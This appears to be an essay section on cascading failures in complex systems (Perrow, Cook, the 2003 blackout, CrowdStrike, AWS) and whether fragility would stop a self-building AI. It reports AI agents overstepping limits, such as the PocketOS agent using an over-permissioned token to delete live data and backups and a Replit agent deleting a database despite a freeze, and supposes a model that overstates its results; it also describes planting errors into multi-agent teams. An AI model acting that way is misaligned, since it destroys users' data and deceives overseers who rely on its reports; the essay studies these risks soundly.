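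Later work has found exceptions on both sides. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that enlarging the training set can stop helping when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but they use "collapse" to mean that errors keep growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues also use it when errors stop shrinking. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counted at least eight definitions in the research. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data prevents collapse for well-behaved models but found others that collapse anyway.

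*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That may be true of the collapsed model, but a company that kept its old data and weights can restart from those. A self-building system could do the same if it detected the decline in time.

Companies can also train only on model output that passes a check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which this worked better than training on the full set of human-written data. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, since it trained on its own games and the rules of Go served as a perfect verifier.

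Outside games, the selection is only as good as the verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that the verifier's bias affects whether filtering helps, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that a verifier with a narrow view of the data can itself cause collapse. For example, if a coding model trains only on its own programs that pass a fixed set of tests, unusual approaches that the tests don't reward will gradually disappear from its training data. Each generation of the model could score higher than the last but have fewer approaches to draw on when the tests change.

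## Why do complex systems fail, and when do failures spread?

The arithmetic of long jobs treats work as a sequence of steps, where an error spoils only the steps after it. In a power grid or a data centre, failures also spread to parts that were working. In a cascading failure, each broken part causes others to break. A system is fragile if a small disturbance can badly damage it. Researchers have argued for forty years over whether complexity alone makes a system fragile.

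### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979, a fault in the cooling system shut down a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. In the control room the valve appeared to be closed, because the indicator light only showed that it had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

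*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which Psych Safety's summary of the book defines as unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible interactions between parts. The second is tight coupling, where parts are linked so directly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how water moves through it. A university is complex, but if one department falls into chaos, the others carry on teaching.

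Perrow called an accident a system accident if it came from failures interacting in a way the designers hadn't anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Replacing the faulty valve or the careless operator therefore won't prevent the next one.

Perrow argued that adding warnings and backups, the usual remedy, makes a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Backups can also share a weakness. In Perrow's opening example, someone without a car has to get to a job interview, but a labour dispute has stopped the buses, so the people who normally ride them have taken all the taxis.

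Perrow also thought that managers of such systems have to meet contradictory needs. To deal with surprises, people on the spot need to be able to investigate and improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time for that, so the response has to be fixed, well drilled and directed from the centre.

The theory is hard to test because Perrow gave no precise way to measure either property, and because a plant that has never had a serious accident may only have been lucky.

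### Systems that always run a little broken

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied safety in hospitals, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems usually keep working because they have so many layers of defence that one fault rarely does much harm. He also says that "complex systems run as broken systems", always full of faults that each seem too minor to be worth the cost of fixing.

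Suppose a plant has three barriers against a fire, and each fails independently 1% of the time. All three fail together one time in a million. If two have been broken for months without anyone noticing, that chance rises to one in 100. The plant looks as safe as before because the third barrier usually works.

In Cook's account, people keep complex systems working despite their flaws. They notice early signs of trouble, move scarce resources to where they expect to need them, keep a way to back out of a bad decision, and sometimes invent a new procedure on the spot. To do this well, they need experience of failure, which they seldom get from a very reliable system. Cook also warns that the fixes people make after an accident tend to add complexity and coupling.

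Cook's "How Complex Systems Fail" is a list of 18 claims from experience, with almost no data. It is also hard to say how much operators do to prevent failures, since accident reports include their mistakes but nobody writes a report when a nurse notices a wrong dose. But if Cook is right that operators routinely prevent failures, a system's good record doesn't show that it could run without them.

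### How one failure becomes many

How far a failure spreads depends on how many others each failure causes. If the average is R, one initial failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives two failures if R is 0.5, ten if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no finite limit, and only the size of the system bounds the expected damage. Small changes in R matter much more when R is near 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure on average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

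Outcomes vary widely around these averages. If R is 0.9 and each failure causes others at random and independently, 41% of initial failures cause no others, while about 2% grow into cascades of more than 100 failures. A system can therefore go for years with only small incidents while R slowly rises.

R also usually changes during a cascade. If ten cables share a load equally and one snaps, each of the others carries 11% more. When only five are left, each carries twice its original load, so the next break is much more likely.

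### Networks that depend on each other

The branching formula leaves out which parts depend on which. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies two networks that depend on each other. For example, power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them.

In one model of a power network and a computer network, each node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main body of the computer network, so those computers and their partner power stations also fail. The failures go back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

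A single random network can hold together as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average. Two interdependent networks need about 2.46. The table shows what the model's equations give for very large networks with an average of four links per node:

| Share of nodes knocked out at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
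| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, which gives its operators some warning. The interdependent pair still has over a third of its nodes working after losing 38% of them, but losing one more percentage point makes the whole pair fail. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later research, also contrasts the gradual decline of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

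Buldyrev and colleagues found that having a few very well-connected hubs can harm a pair of interdependent networks, even though it protects a single network from random failures, which seldom hit a hub. In an interdependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

Real networks don't match this model closely. Many power stations can run for a while without their control computers, and many computers have batteries. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, also covers cases where only some nodes depend on the other network. If the share of dependent nodes is small enough, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. A backup battery can therefore keep one computer running and also remove one of the links that make a sudden collapse possible.

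### Built for the expected

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that protecting a system against expected problems makes it more sensitive to unexpected ones. They use a simple computer model of a forest, in which each square of a grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. When trees grow at random, one spark burns nearly all of a dense forest. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can plant densely, leave thin firebreaks in the right places, and expect trees to remain on more than 90% of the squares after a fire.

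Suppose a forest has 900 trees in the west and 900 in the east, and 90% of sparks land in the west. The forester can build enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 12 stands. The best plan is nine stands of 100 trees in the west and three of 300 in the east. An average fire then burns 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 trees, compared with 150 if all 12 stands were the same size. But if the weather changes and 90% of sparks start landing in the east, the average rises to 280, while with equal stands it would still be 150.

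The carefully planned forest is also sensitive to small flaws. One tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through, whereas an extra tree in a random forest makes almost no difference. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system, but they see the same combination of robustness and fragility elsewhere. A computer network copes well with the loss of a router but badly with a bug in its software. Engineers can reduce this sensitivity by accepting a lower yield, for example by making the firebreaks wider than seems necessary.

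### The blackout of August 2003

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power on 14 August 2003. The official investigators reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004):

1. Shortly after 14:14, the program that raised alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, froze. Nothing told the operators that it had stopped.
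2. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The program moved automatically to a backup server, still frozen, and 13 minutes later the backup failed as well.
3. By 15:08 technicians had restarted the main server. Its diagnostics looked normal, and they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. They weren't.
4. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.
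5. Callers from neighbouring organisations reported signs of trouble. The operators, who had seen no alarms, discounted much of what they heard.
6. At 16:05:57 a fourth line became overloaded. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when there is a short circuit, couldn't distinguish the overload from a distant short circuit and disconnected the line.
7. Within five minutes, similar relays had disconnected 13 more important lines. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

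The organisation that oversaw the region's grid might have noticed the danger. But that afternoon an analyst there had turned off a monitoring program's automatic schedule to fix a problem, and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

Trees triggered the cascade, and it spread because electricity moves to the remaining lines as soon as one shuts down. For about an hour, the grid settled after each loss, and people had time to act but didn't know they needed to. By the time they knew, they had no time left. The Task Force thought that without the relays, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something, although nobody could predict the exact delay. The relays worked as designed, but each protected its own line by shutting it down, which put more load on the others. Automatically cutting off some customers around Cleveland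 might have stopped the cascade, but FirstEnergy had no system for doing that.

Disconnection also stopped the blackout from spreading. Once lines to the south and west had shut down, the disturbance couldn't travel further in those directions. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its power because it had enough plants of its own to meet demand. FirstEnergy's staff fixed the alarms early the next morning by restarting the whole computer system. Operators and plant crews had to restore the grid piece by piece, which took four days in some places.

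The Task Force's conclusion that the blackout could have been prevented doesn't quite contradict Perrow, whose claim is about a whole class of accidents. Cutting back trees could have prevented this blackout, but FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, and the relays would have disconnected overloaded lines just as quickly after a storm.

### The same fault everywhere

On 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because they all ran CrowdStrike's security software and had received the same faulty file. The crashes didn't cause one another, unlike the failures in Ohio, where one led to the next.

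The fault had been in the software for months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software was written to use a list of 21 values, but another part supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the tests and the early files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never read it. The file of 19 July required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of the list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer. An automatic checker had approved the file, but it was also written as if there would be 21 values.

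Any one of three safeguards could have stopped or limited the damage, but all were missing. The program didn't check the length of the list before reading from it, no test tried a specific value in the 21st place, and CrowdStrike didn't release such files in stages. If 1% of the computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed, because they crashed again at startup, before they could download a correction. People had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges the "round-the-clock efforts" of customers and partners, who did this work alongside the company's own staff. Ten days later, about 99% of the computers were back online.

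The branching formula would give a misleading impression of this risk. R was close to zero, since a crashed computer didn't crash its neighbour, but millions of computers failed initially because they shared a supplier.

### When the repair system breaks

In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia began in software that was meant to recover from faults by itself. AWS, which rents computers to other companies, describes the outage in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the network addresses that lead to the database. Three independent copies of a second program put these plans into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

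That night, one copy was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a newer one. The late copy replaced that newer plan with its own older one. The other copy was clearing out old plans, and it then deleted this one, which was now in use. The database no longer had an address, and none of the copies could apply a new plan.

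AWS's engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but the outage went on for almost another 12 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, which took so long that the renewals expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers limited new requests and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queue. Later that morning, delays in sending out network settings caused healthy equipment to fail automatic health checks, and a safeguard took it out of service. The engineers had to turn the safeguard off.

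This failure fits Perrow's argument very well, because two of the copies meant to provide safety had interfered with each other. A single copy couldn't have failed this way, although it would have been more vulnerable to ordinary breakdowns.

| | Trigger | Coupling | Missing barrier | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Trees touching power lines | Power moves to other lines at once | Working alarms, and a way to cut demand | Technicians, grid operators and plant crews |
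| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file that used the 21st value | The same file on millions of computers | A length check, a better test, a release in stages | Customers, partners and company staff |
| AWS, 2025 | One program running late | Many services need one database | A second check before applying a plan | AWS engineers |

These outages are a poor guide to how often complex systems fail, since people write long reports only about the worst ones. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that cloud services became more dependable overall in 2025, but the worst outages got worse. Google and Microsoft both had outages that hit several regions at once, so even customers who had prepared to switch to another region probably lost service. We would expect this combination from Carlson and Doyle's model, but one year of data isn't much evidence for the model.

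### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect complex systems to be robust. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the unfinished assembly on the bench falls apart. Tempus puts each watch together in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

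If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 small assemblies for each watch, but each attempt at one succeeds 90% of the time. Tempus goes out of business because he takes far longer to make a watch. Simon estimated that he would take about 4,000 times as long, but an exact count of the parts each has to place gives a figure nearer 2,000.

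Simon concluded that the complex systems we see around us will mostly have Hora's modular structure, because the others would never have been finished. He called such systems "nearly decomposable". Parts within a module affect each other strongly and quickly, while the modules affect each other weakly and slowly. In the branching model, R may therefore be high inside a module but low between modules, so a failure can wreck one module without spreading to the others.

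This is a good argument that more parts need not make a system more fragile. Hora could still make a watch with 10,000 parts by adding one more level of units. But much depends on the word "nearly". AWS's three copies looked like separate modules and ran in separate places, but they all wrote to the same records. Engineers can diagram a system's modules and still miss an important link between them.

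### The internet and living things

The internet has grown from four computers in 1969 to billions of devices without ever failing as a whole. It consists of tens of thousands of networks run by different organisations, and when one link fails, data can usually take another route. Engineers also learned from a serious cascade early on. In October 1986, a connection between two sites in Berkeley, California, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending data that hadn't arrived, which made the congestion worse, much as the expired renewals did at AWS. The computer scientist Van Jacobson then worked out how computers could slow down when data goes missing. Computers now send less data when the network is congested, so this kind of cascade usually stops by itself.

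Living things are far more complex than any power grid, yet they cope with constant failure. A human body replaces billions of cells a day and can live with one kidney. But Carlson and Doyle cite organisms as an example of systems that are both robust and hypersensitive, because a change to one gene can be disastrous.

Every organism dies eventually, and most species that have ever existed are extinct. Life has lasted for nearly four billion years because every disaster has left some organisms alive. That is reassuring about life in general, but much less so about any particular organism. Similarly, the internet has lasted while many of the companies and services on it have disappeared.

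### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. One was the crew of an aircraft carrier. Planes land as often as once a minute on a moving deck with fuel and explosives nearby, and many of the crew are very young and leave within a few years.

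The researchers found that such organisations train constantly, have people check each other's work, and encourage them to report their own mistakes. In quiet periods, orders come down through the ranks, but when things get busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. This is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma because the crew has both central discipline and local judgement, though at different times.

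These organisations do not clearly disprove Perrow's theory. An aircraft carrier can send planes around again or stop flying for the day, and air traffic controllers, whom the Berkeley researchers also studied, keep planes miles apart. That slack gives controllers time to correct a mistake. These organisations seem to be safe partly because they have loosened the tight coupling that worried Perrow.

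PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), from a US government site on patient safety, calls Perrow's theory the more pessimistic of the two. Critics have called it needlessly pessimistic about what good design can achieve. Some of the disagreement comes from whether people consider the risk at one system or across many. Suppose a nuclear plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Its risk over 40 years is 0.4%, so its staff could fairly call it highly reliable. Across 400 such plants, the chance of at least one serious accident in that time is about 80%, so Perrow could also fairly call such accidents normal.

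### The features that make a system fragile

Coupling can explain why, in each of the three outages, some parts of the system survived and others failed. The surviving parts weren't noticeably simpler, so complexity can't explain the difference. New England's grid was about as complex as Ohio's, but it could separate from its neighbours and still meet its own demand. At AWS, servers already running kept running because only starting a new one required the database. Windows computers that were switched off when CrowdStrike's file went out were unaffected.

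Failures spread where one part could affect the next faster than anyone could respond, or where many parts relied on the same file or database. They spread further when nobody could see what had already broken. An alarm system that fails silently is worse than none, because operators without alarms would have kept checking the grid themselves.

It also matters whether people can make repairs while the system is down. CrowdStrike's customers couldn't download the correction to a computer that kept crashing. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery. FirstEnergy's staff considered fully restarting the alarm system at 15:42, but decided the grid was too precarious for them to go without the screens that still worked.

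Complexity still matters indirectly, because each new part can create a link that nobody notices. Engineers can limit the damage from such links by leaving slack, dividing the system into parts that can run alone, and introducing changes gradually. After a six-hour outage in February 2026, the network company Cloudflare promised to add monitoring that detects changes happening too fast or too broadly, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

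These safeguards have drawbacks. Spare power lines stand partly idle, and a gradual release can itself be dangerous. If a security company takes a week to send out protection against a new attack, most of its customers remain exposed for several days.

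## Would fragility stop a self-building AI, or make it more dangerous?

With the study of large outages in hand, the critics' reply to Good can be more precise:

1. A self-building AI would be a complex, tightly coupled system.
2. In such systems, failures spread from part to part.
3. At present, people contain those failures and repair the damage.
4. Without people, the process would therefore break down before it took over anything.

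The first two steps follow Perrow, and the third follows Cook. The fourth needs further support, because a process can break down many times and still finish if something restarts it each time.

### How tightly coupled is AI research?

An AI laboratory is complex in Perrow's sense, since its code, data, chips and models often interact in ways nobody planned. But much of its work is loosely coupled, which makes it more like Perrow's university than his nuclear plant. If a training run crashes, the laboratory loses some computing time, but software can restart the run from the last saved copy of the weights, and the delay does no further damage.

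Taking people out would probably tighten the coupling. An engineer who reviews a change before it goes into use also delays it, and somebody may notice a mistake during the delay. Agents can hand work to each other in seconds. Designers could restore a delay by, for example, testing every new tool on a few machines for a day, but a laboratory racing its competitors has a reason to skip that.

The first step of the argument fits AI services better than AI research. If a bank's payments depend on a model, an outage disrupts them within minutes, while a research project can usually wait a few days.

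### How errors spread in teams of agents

Teams of AI agents did badly when researchers first studied them closely. Cemri and Pan (2025) found that seven ready-made frameworks for organising such teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They analysed 1,642 recorded runs and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Fixing one team's workflow improved its results by only 9.4%. The models in those teams are now several generations old, so the failure rates are mostly of historical interest. More recent studies look at how one agent's mistake spreads to the others.

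In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of six multi-agent frameworks by adding a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. Every agent ended up adopting the error in five of the six frameworks, including some that had an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

Their mathematical model has a threshold much like the one in the branching model of cascades. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading a message from an agent that already has it, and let δ be the share of agents with the error that drop it in each round. If all *n* agents in a team read each other's messages, a rare error spreads at first when

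β(*n* − 1) > δ

For teams of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. In a team of five, the left side is 1.48, about 60 times the right side. Because δ is a share and can't exceed 1, better correction alone couldn't stop the error from spreading in a team that size. The agents would also have to trust each other less or read fewer of each other's messages.

The experiment is better evidence of how far a trusted mistake spreads than of how gullible agents are, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions. An office worker who read in a memo from head office that the files had moved would also look in the new place.

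How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a manager agent directs workers, an error that started with the manager infected the whole team. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

A manager can also stop errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. By their measure, errors multiplied 17.2-fold before the final result when agents worked separately and pooled their answers, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work first. So a manager filters out many of the workers' errors but passes its own on to everybody. Carlson and Doyle describe the same trade-off in their well-planned forest.

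A self-building AI wouldn't have to use a team for everything. Kim and colleagues found that the best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides up easily. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Their formula for predicting performance explains only about 37% of the variation in results, but it correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents in 87% of new cases. A system that could make that choice would avoid some of these failures.

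Thousands of copies of one model are likely to read the same documents and follow similar instructions. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared errors matter in teams of agents that answer questions. A factual error shown to one agent lowered the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in material shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

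Using more capable models may not help teams of AIs catch their own errors. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), teams of large models reach almost complete agreement and correct hardly any errors, while small models stay more independent. The paper attributes this to capable models arguing more persuasively, which makes the others more likely to defer to them. It is a position paper, written to make a case, but the finding fits the evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

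*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that when some members were faulty, teams of language models stayed more reliable than teams of traditional software agents, however the members were connected. This is consistent with the other studies, because a model can reject an odd message that a simpler program would accept, yet still accept a plausible false one. On the whole, the second step of the argument holds for the teams that researchers have tested, though much depends on how the teams are arranged.

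### Who repairs the damage now?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. SC Media reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token with much wider permissions than the job needed to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command that deleted the storage holding both the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

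The company's founder, Crane, reported the loss and asked the agent to explain. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent admitted it had guessed and hadn't understood the command before running it. Crane then spent hours with customers reconstructing their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes all data since the last usable backup, three months earlier, as lost. But Railway had its own disaster backups, and its staff restored the data within an hour, presumably of starting work on it.

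People did both the makeshift repair and the real one, though a program could probably have done the real one. PocketOS recovered because a copy of its data was stored where the agent couldn't reach it, and a self-building system could keep such copies too. A delay before the deletion took effect would have been an even simpler safeguard, and Railway has admitted that this command lacked one.

An earlier case shows why it matters whether a safeguard only tells an AI agent not to do something or prevents it from doing it. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though a freeze on all changes was in force. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, documented the deletion. The freeze evidently didn't prevent the agent from making changes.

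Companies don't always agree that the agent was to blame. In December 2025, Amazon's engineers let its Kiro coding tool make some changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A cost calculator for AWS customers was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon calls this user error and says it affected one service in parts of mainland China. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document from March originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. Both accounts of the December outage could be true, because engineers can give a tool permissions that a cautious colleague would use safely, and the tool can then use them to do damage.

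These cases support the third step, but they are weak evidence of how often agents need rescuing, because nobody writes an article about an agent that breaks something and repairs it a minute later.

### Can agents find and repair faults?

When one agent in a team goes wrong, the agents that depend on it also do worse, so the agent whose quality drops most may not be the faulty one. Yu and colleagues' method subtracts the part of each agent's drop that can be attributed to the agents it depends on. Suppose a researcher agent's quality drops by 8 points, and a writer agent that uses its work drops by 10. If the writer usually loses three-quarters of what the researcher loses, the method attributes 6 of the writer's 10 points to the researcher, leaving 4. None of the researcher's 8 points can be attributed to another agent, so the researcher is more likely to be the faulty one.

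In tests, this method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, while choosing the agent with the largest change worked 43% of the time. Disabling parts of several teams cut accuracy from about 32% to 17%. Restoring the original instructions of just one agent, chosen by the method, brought it back to 31%.

That is nearly a full recovery, but the fault was easy to repair. The researchers had broken the agents deliberately and still had the original instructions, so the repair amounted to rolling back one part. The teams also used fairly small models to answer questions, which is much simpler than running a laboratory.

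There is better evidence from real work that AI can handle obvious faults. Claude took about two hours to find why Anthropic's training runs were crashing, and software dealt with nearly all the interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3. Faults in a plan are harder to handle because, as Wang and colleagues found, an agent restored to a saved state may follow the same bad plan again.

Checking messages before they spread is another kind of automatic repair. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to be rewritten and can look for outside evidence on uncertain claims. This kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. That is a large improvement on teams in which the error usually reached everybody, but a system that does thousands of jobs a day would still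 let many errors through.

Repairs can cause new failures. In November 2026, a string of US outages hit banks, airlines and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini (2026) explains in *A failure of implementation* that AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies rush to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors working on the fixes. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

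*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were trying to install "more than the system was designed for". The fixes may not explain all of the month's outages, since *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the outages probably weren't connected.

AI had done the diagnosis in these cases, and people were installing the repairs under pressure. Agents could test more repairs in the time available, which is a reason to have them do the installation too. But one software executive told Forlini that a model that finds a flaw in seconds may not be able to predict what else will break when somebody fixes it. The code often doesn't show which other systems have come to depend on the flawed part.

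### When a failed round only costs time

The Darwin Gödel Machine often broke its own code, but it discarded the broken versions and continued from its archive. If a share *q* of rounds fails, and each failure wastes only that round, each success takes 1/(1 − *q*) rounds on average. That is two rounds if half of them fail and ten if 90% fail, so a process like this can be very fragile and still make progress.

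A failure that also destroys the archive would end the process. If each round has a 1% chance of such a failure, the process has a 61% chance of getting through 50 rounds. If five projects each face this risk independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 99%. If the risk is instead a fault at a single hosting company that would destroy all five archives, the chance falls back to 61%.

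The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on how often failures are unrecoverable, and on whether separate projects have them at the same time, much more than on how often something breaks. No one has measured either of the first two for a self-building AI, because none exists.

Backups protect a system best when they differ from the original. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* contrasts technology with ecosystems, where several species can often do the same job in different ways. A backup program is usually a copy of the original, so it has the same faults. Identical copies help when a disk fails, but not when the code is wrong, and someone then has to correct every copy. A laboratory could keep models from different companies for emergencies, but it would probably want most of its agents to run on its best model.

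Staged release has a similar limit. It would have confined CrowdStrike's faulty file to a small share of computers because the file crashed them immediately. A fault that takes three months to appear will have reached everyone by then, unless each stage lasts longer than three months.

Some failures can't be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. Editors can redo the work, but that won't recover the time they lost. If an agent pays a stranger, publishes a secret or lets a patient go without treatment, restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't reverse what happened. If somebody copies a model's weights to computers outside the company, the company can delete only its own copy.

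Rollback also gets harder with time. Manheim points out that software may contain a fault for many versions before anyone finds it. By then, the last version without the fault may no longer work with the systems around it. A self-building AI could have this problem with its aims. Suppose the second model in a line starts to overstate its results, and nobody notices until the sixth. Going back to the first model means giving up five generations of progress, and every tool written for the sixth may need changing. Yet the fault wouldn't stop the models from building successors. They would go on doing so with worse aims, which might be worse than a breakdown.

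The argument also assumes that people leave early, but they would probably keep repairing the machines for as long as their businesses ran on them, even if they could no longer correct the AI's goals. An electrician can keep a data centre running without controlling what it computes. While the system still needs people to replace its chips, they may depend on it just as much.

So fragility is a good reason to expect a self-building process to be slower and messier than Good's five steps suggest. It would stop the process only if unrecoverable failures were common, or if people withheld repairs that the system couldn't make itself.

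### Breaking down while others depend on it

Even if the critics are right that a self-building AI would eventually collapse, that is reassuring only if it collapses before anybody relies on it. An AI that took over a country's payments and power supply and then collapsed would be worse than one that failed in the laboratory, and might be worse than one that kept working.

Most warnings about superintelligence concern a system that pursues a bad aim and succeeds. A system can also cause harm by breaking down, either because people rely on it and it stops, or because it does something destructive as it fails. This kind of harm doesn't require a bad aim, and it takes much less ability. The PocketOS agent was capable enough to find a token and use it, but it didn't check what its command would delete.

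Manheim's hypothesis about civilisation-wide breakdown builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention may devastate civilisation by default. Manheim argues that collapse doesn't require any single dangerous invention. If technological development continues indefinitely, useful technologies may pile up and depend on each other until a shock big enough to bring everything down becomes almost certain.

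Farming shows how this might happen. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some animals. A modern one may need satellite positioning, chips, internet access and servers run by someone else. If a farm needs three things, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. If it needs 50, the chance is about 39%. The farmer can often work around a failure, but less easily once the old equipment is gone.

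Manheim thinks that a collapse on this scale has three preconditions:

- People can't replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
- Failures are rare enough that systems grow beyond what anyone can maintain before something goes wrong.
- One failure sets off others, or many systems depend on the same part.

Self-building AI could meet all three conditions. If a model has spent years redesigning a bank's software, nobody may be able to take over its work. Models that repair small faults quickly would make failures rare. And thousands of organisations might use the same few models, just as millions of computers used the same CrowdStrike file.

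The second precondition is the least intuitive, because rarer failures sound like an improvement. Suppose ten hospitals use an AI system that fails for an hour every month, and all of them keep paper forms ready. That causes 120 hospital-hours of disruption a year. The developer then improves the system until it fails only once in ten years, but by then a thousand hospitals use it and have thrown away their forms, so a failure disrupts them all for a day. That one failure causes 24,000 hospital-hours of disruption, an average of 2,400 a year, which is 20 times as many as before. The system's record will look excellent until it fails, and it may still be worth having for what it does on all the other days.

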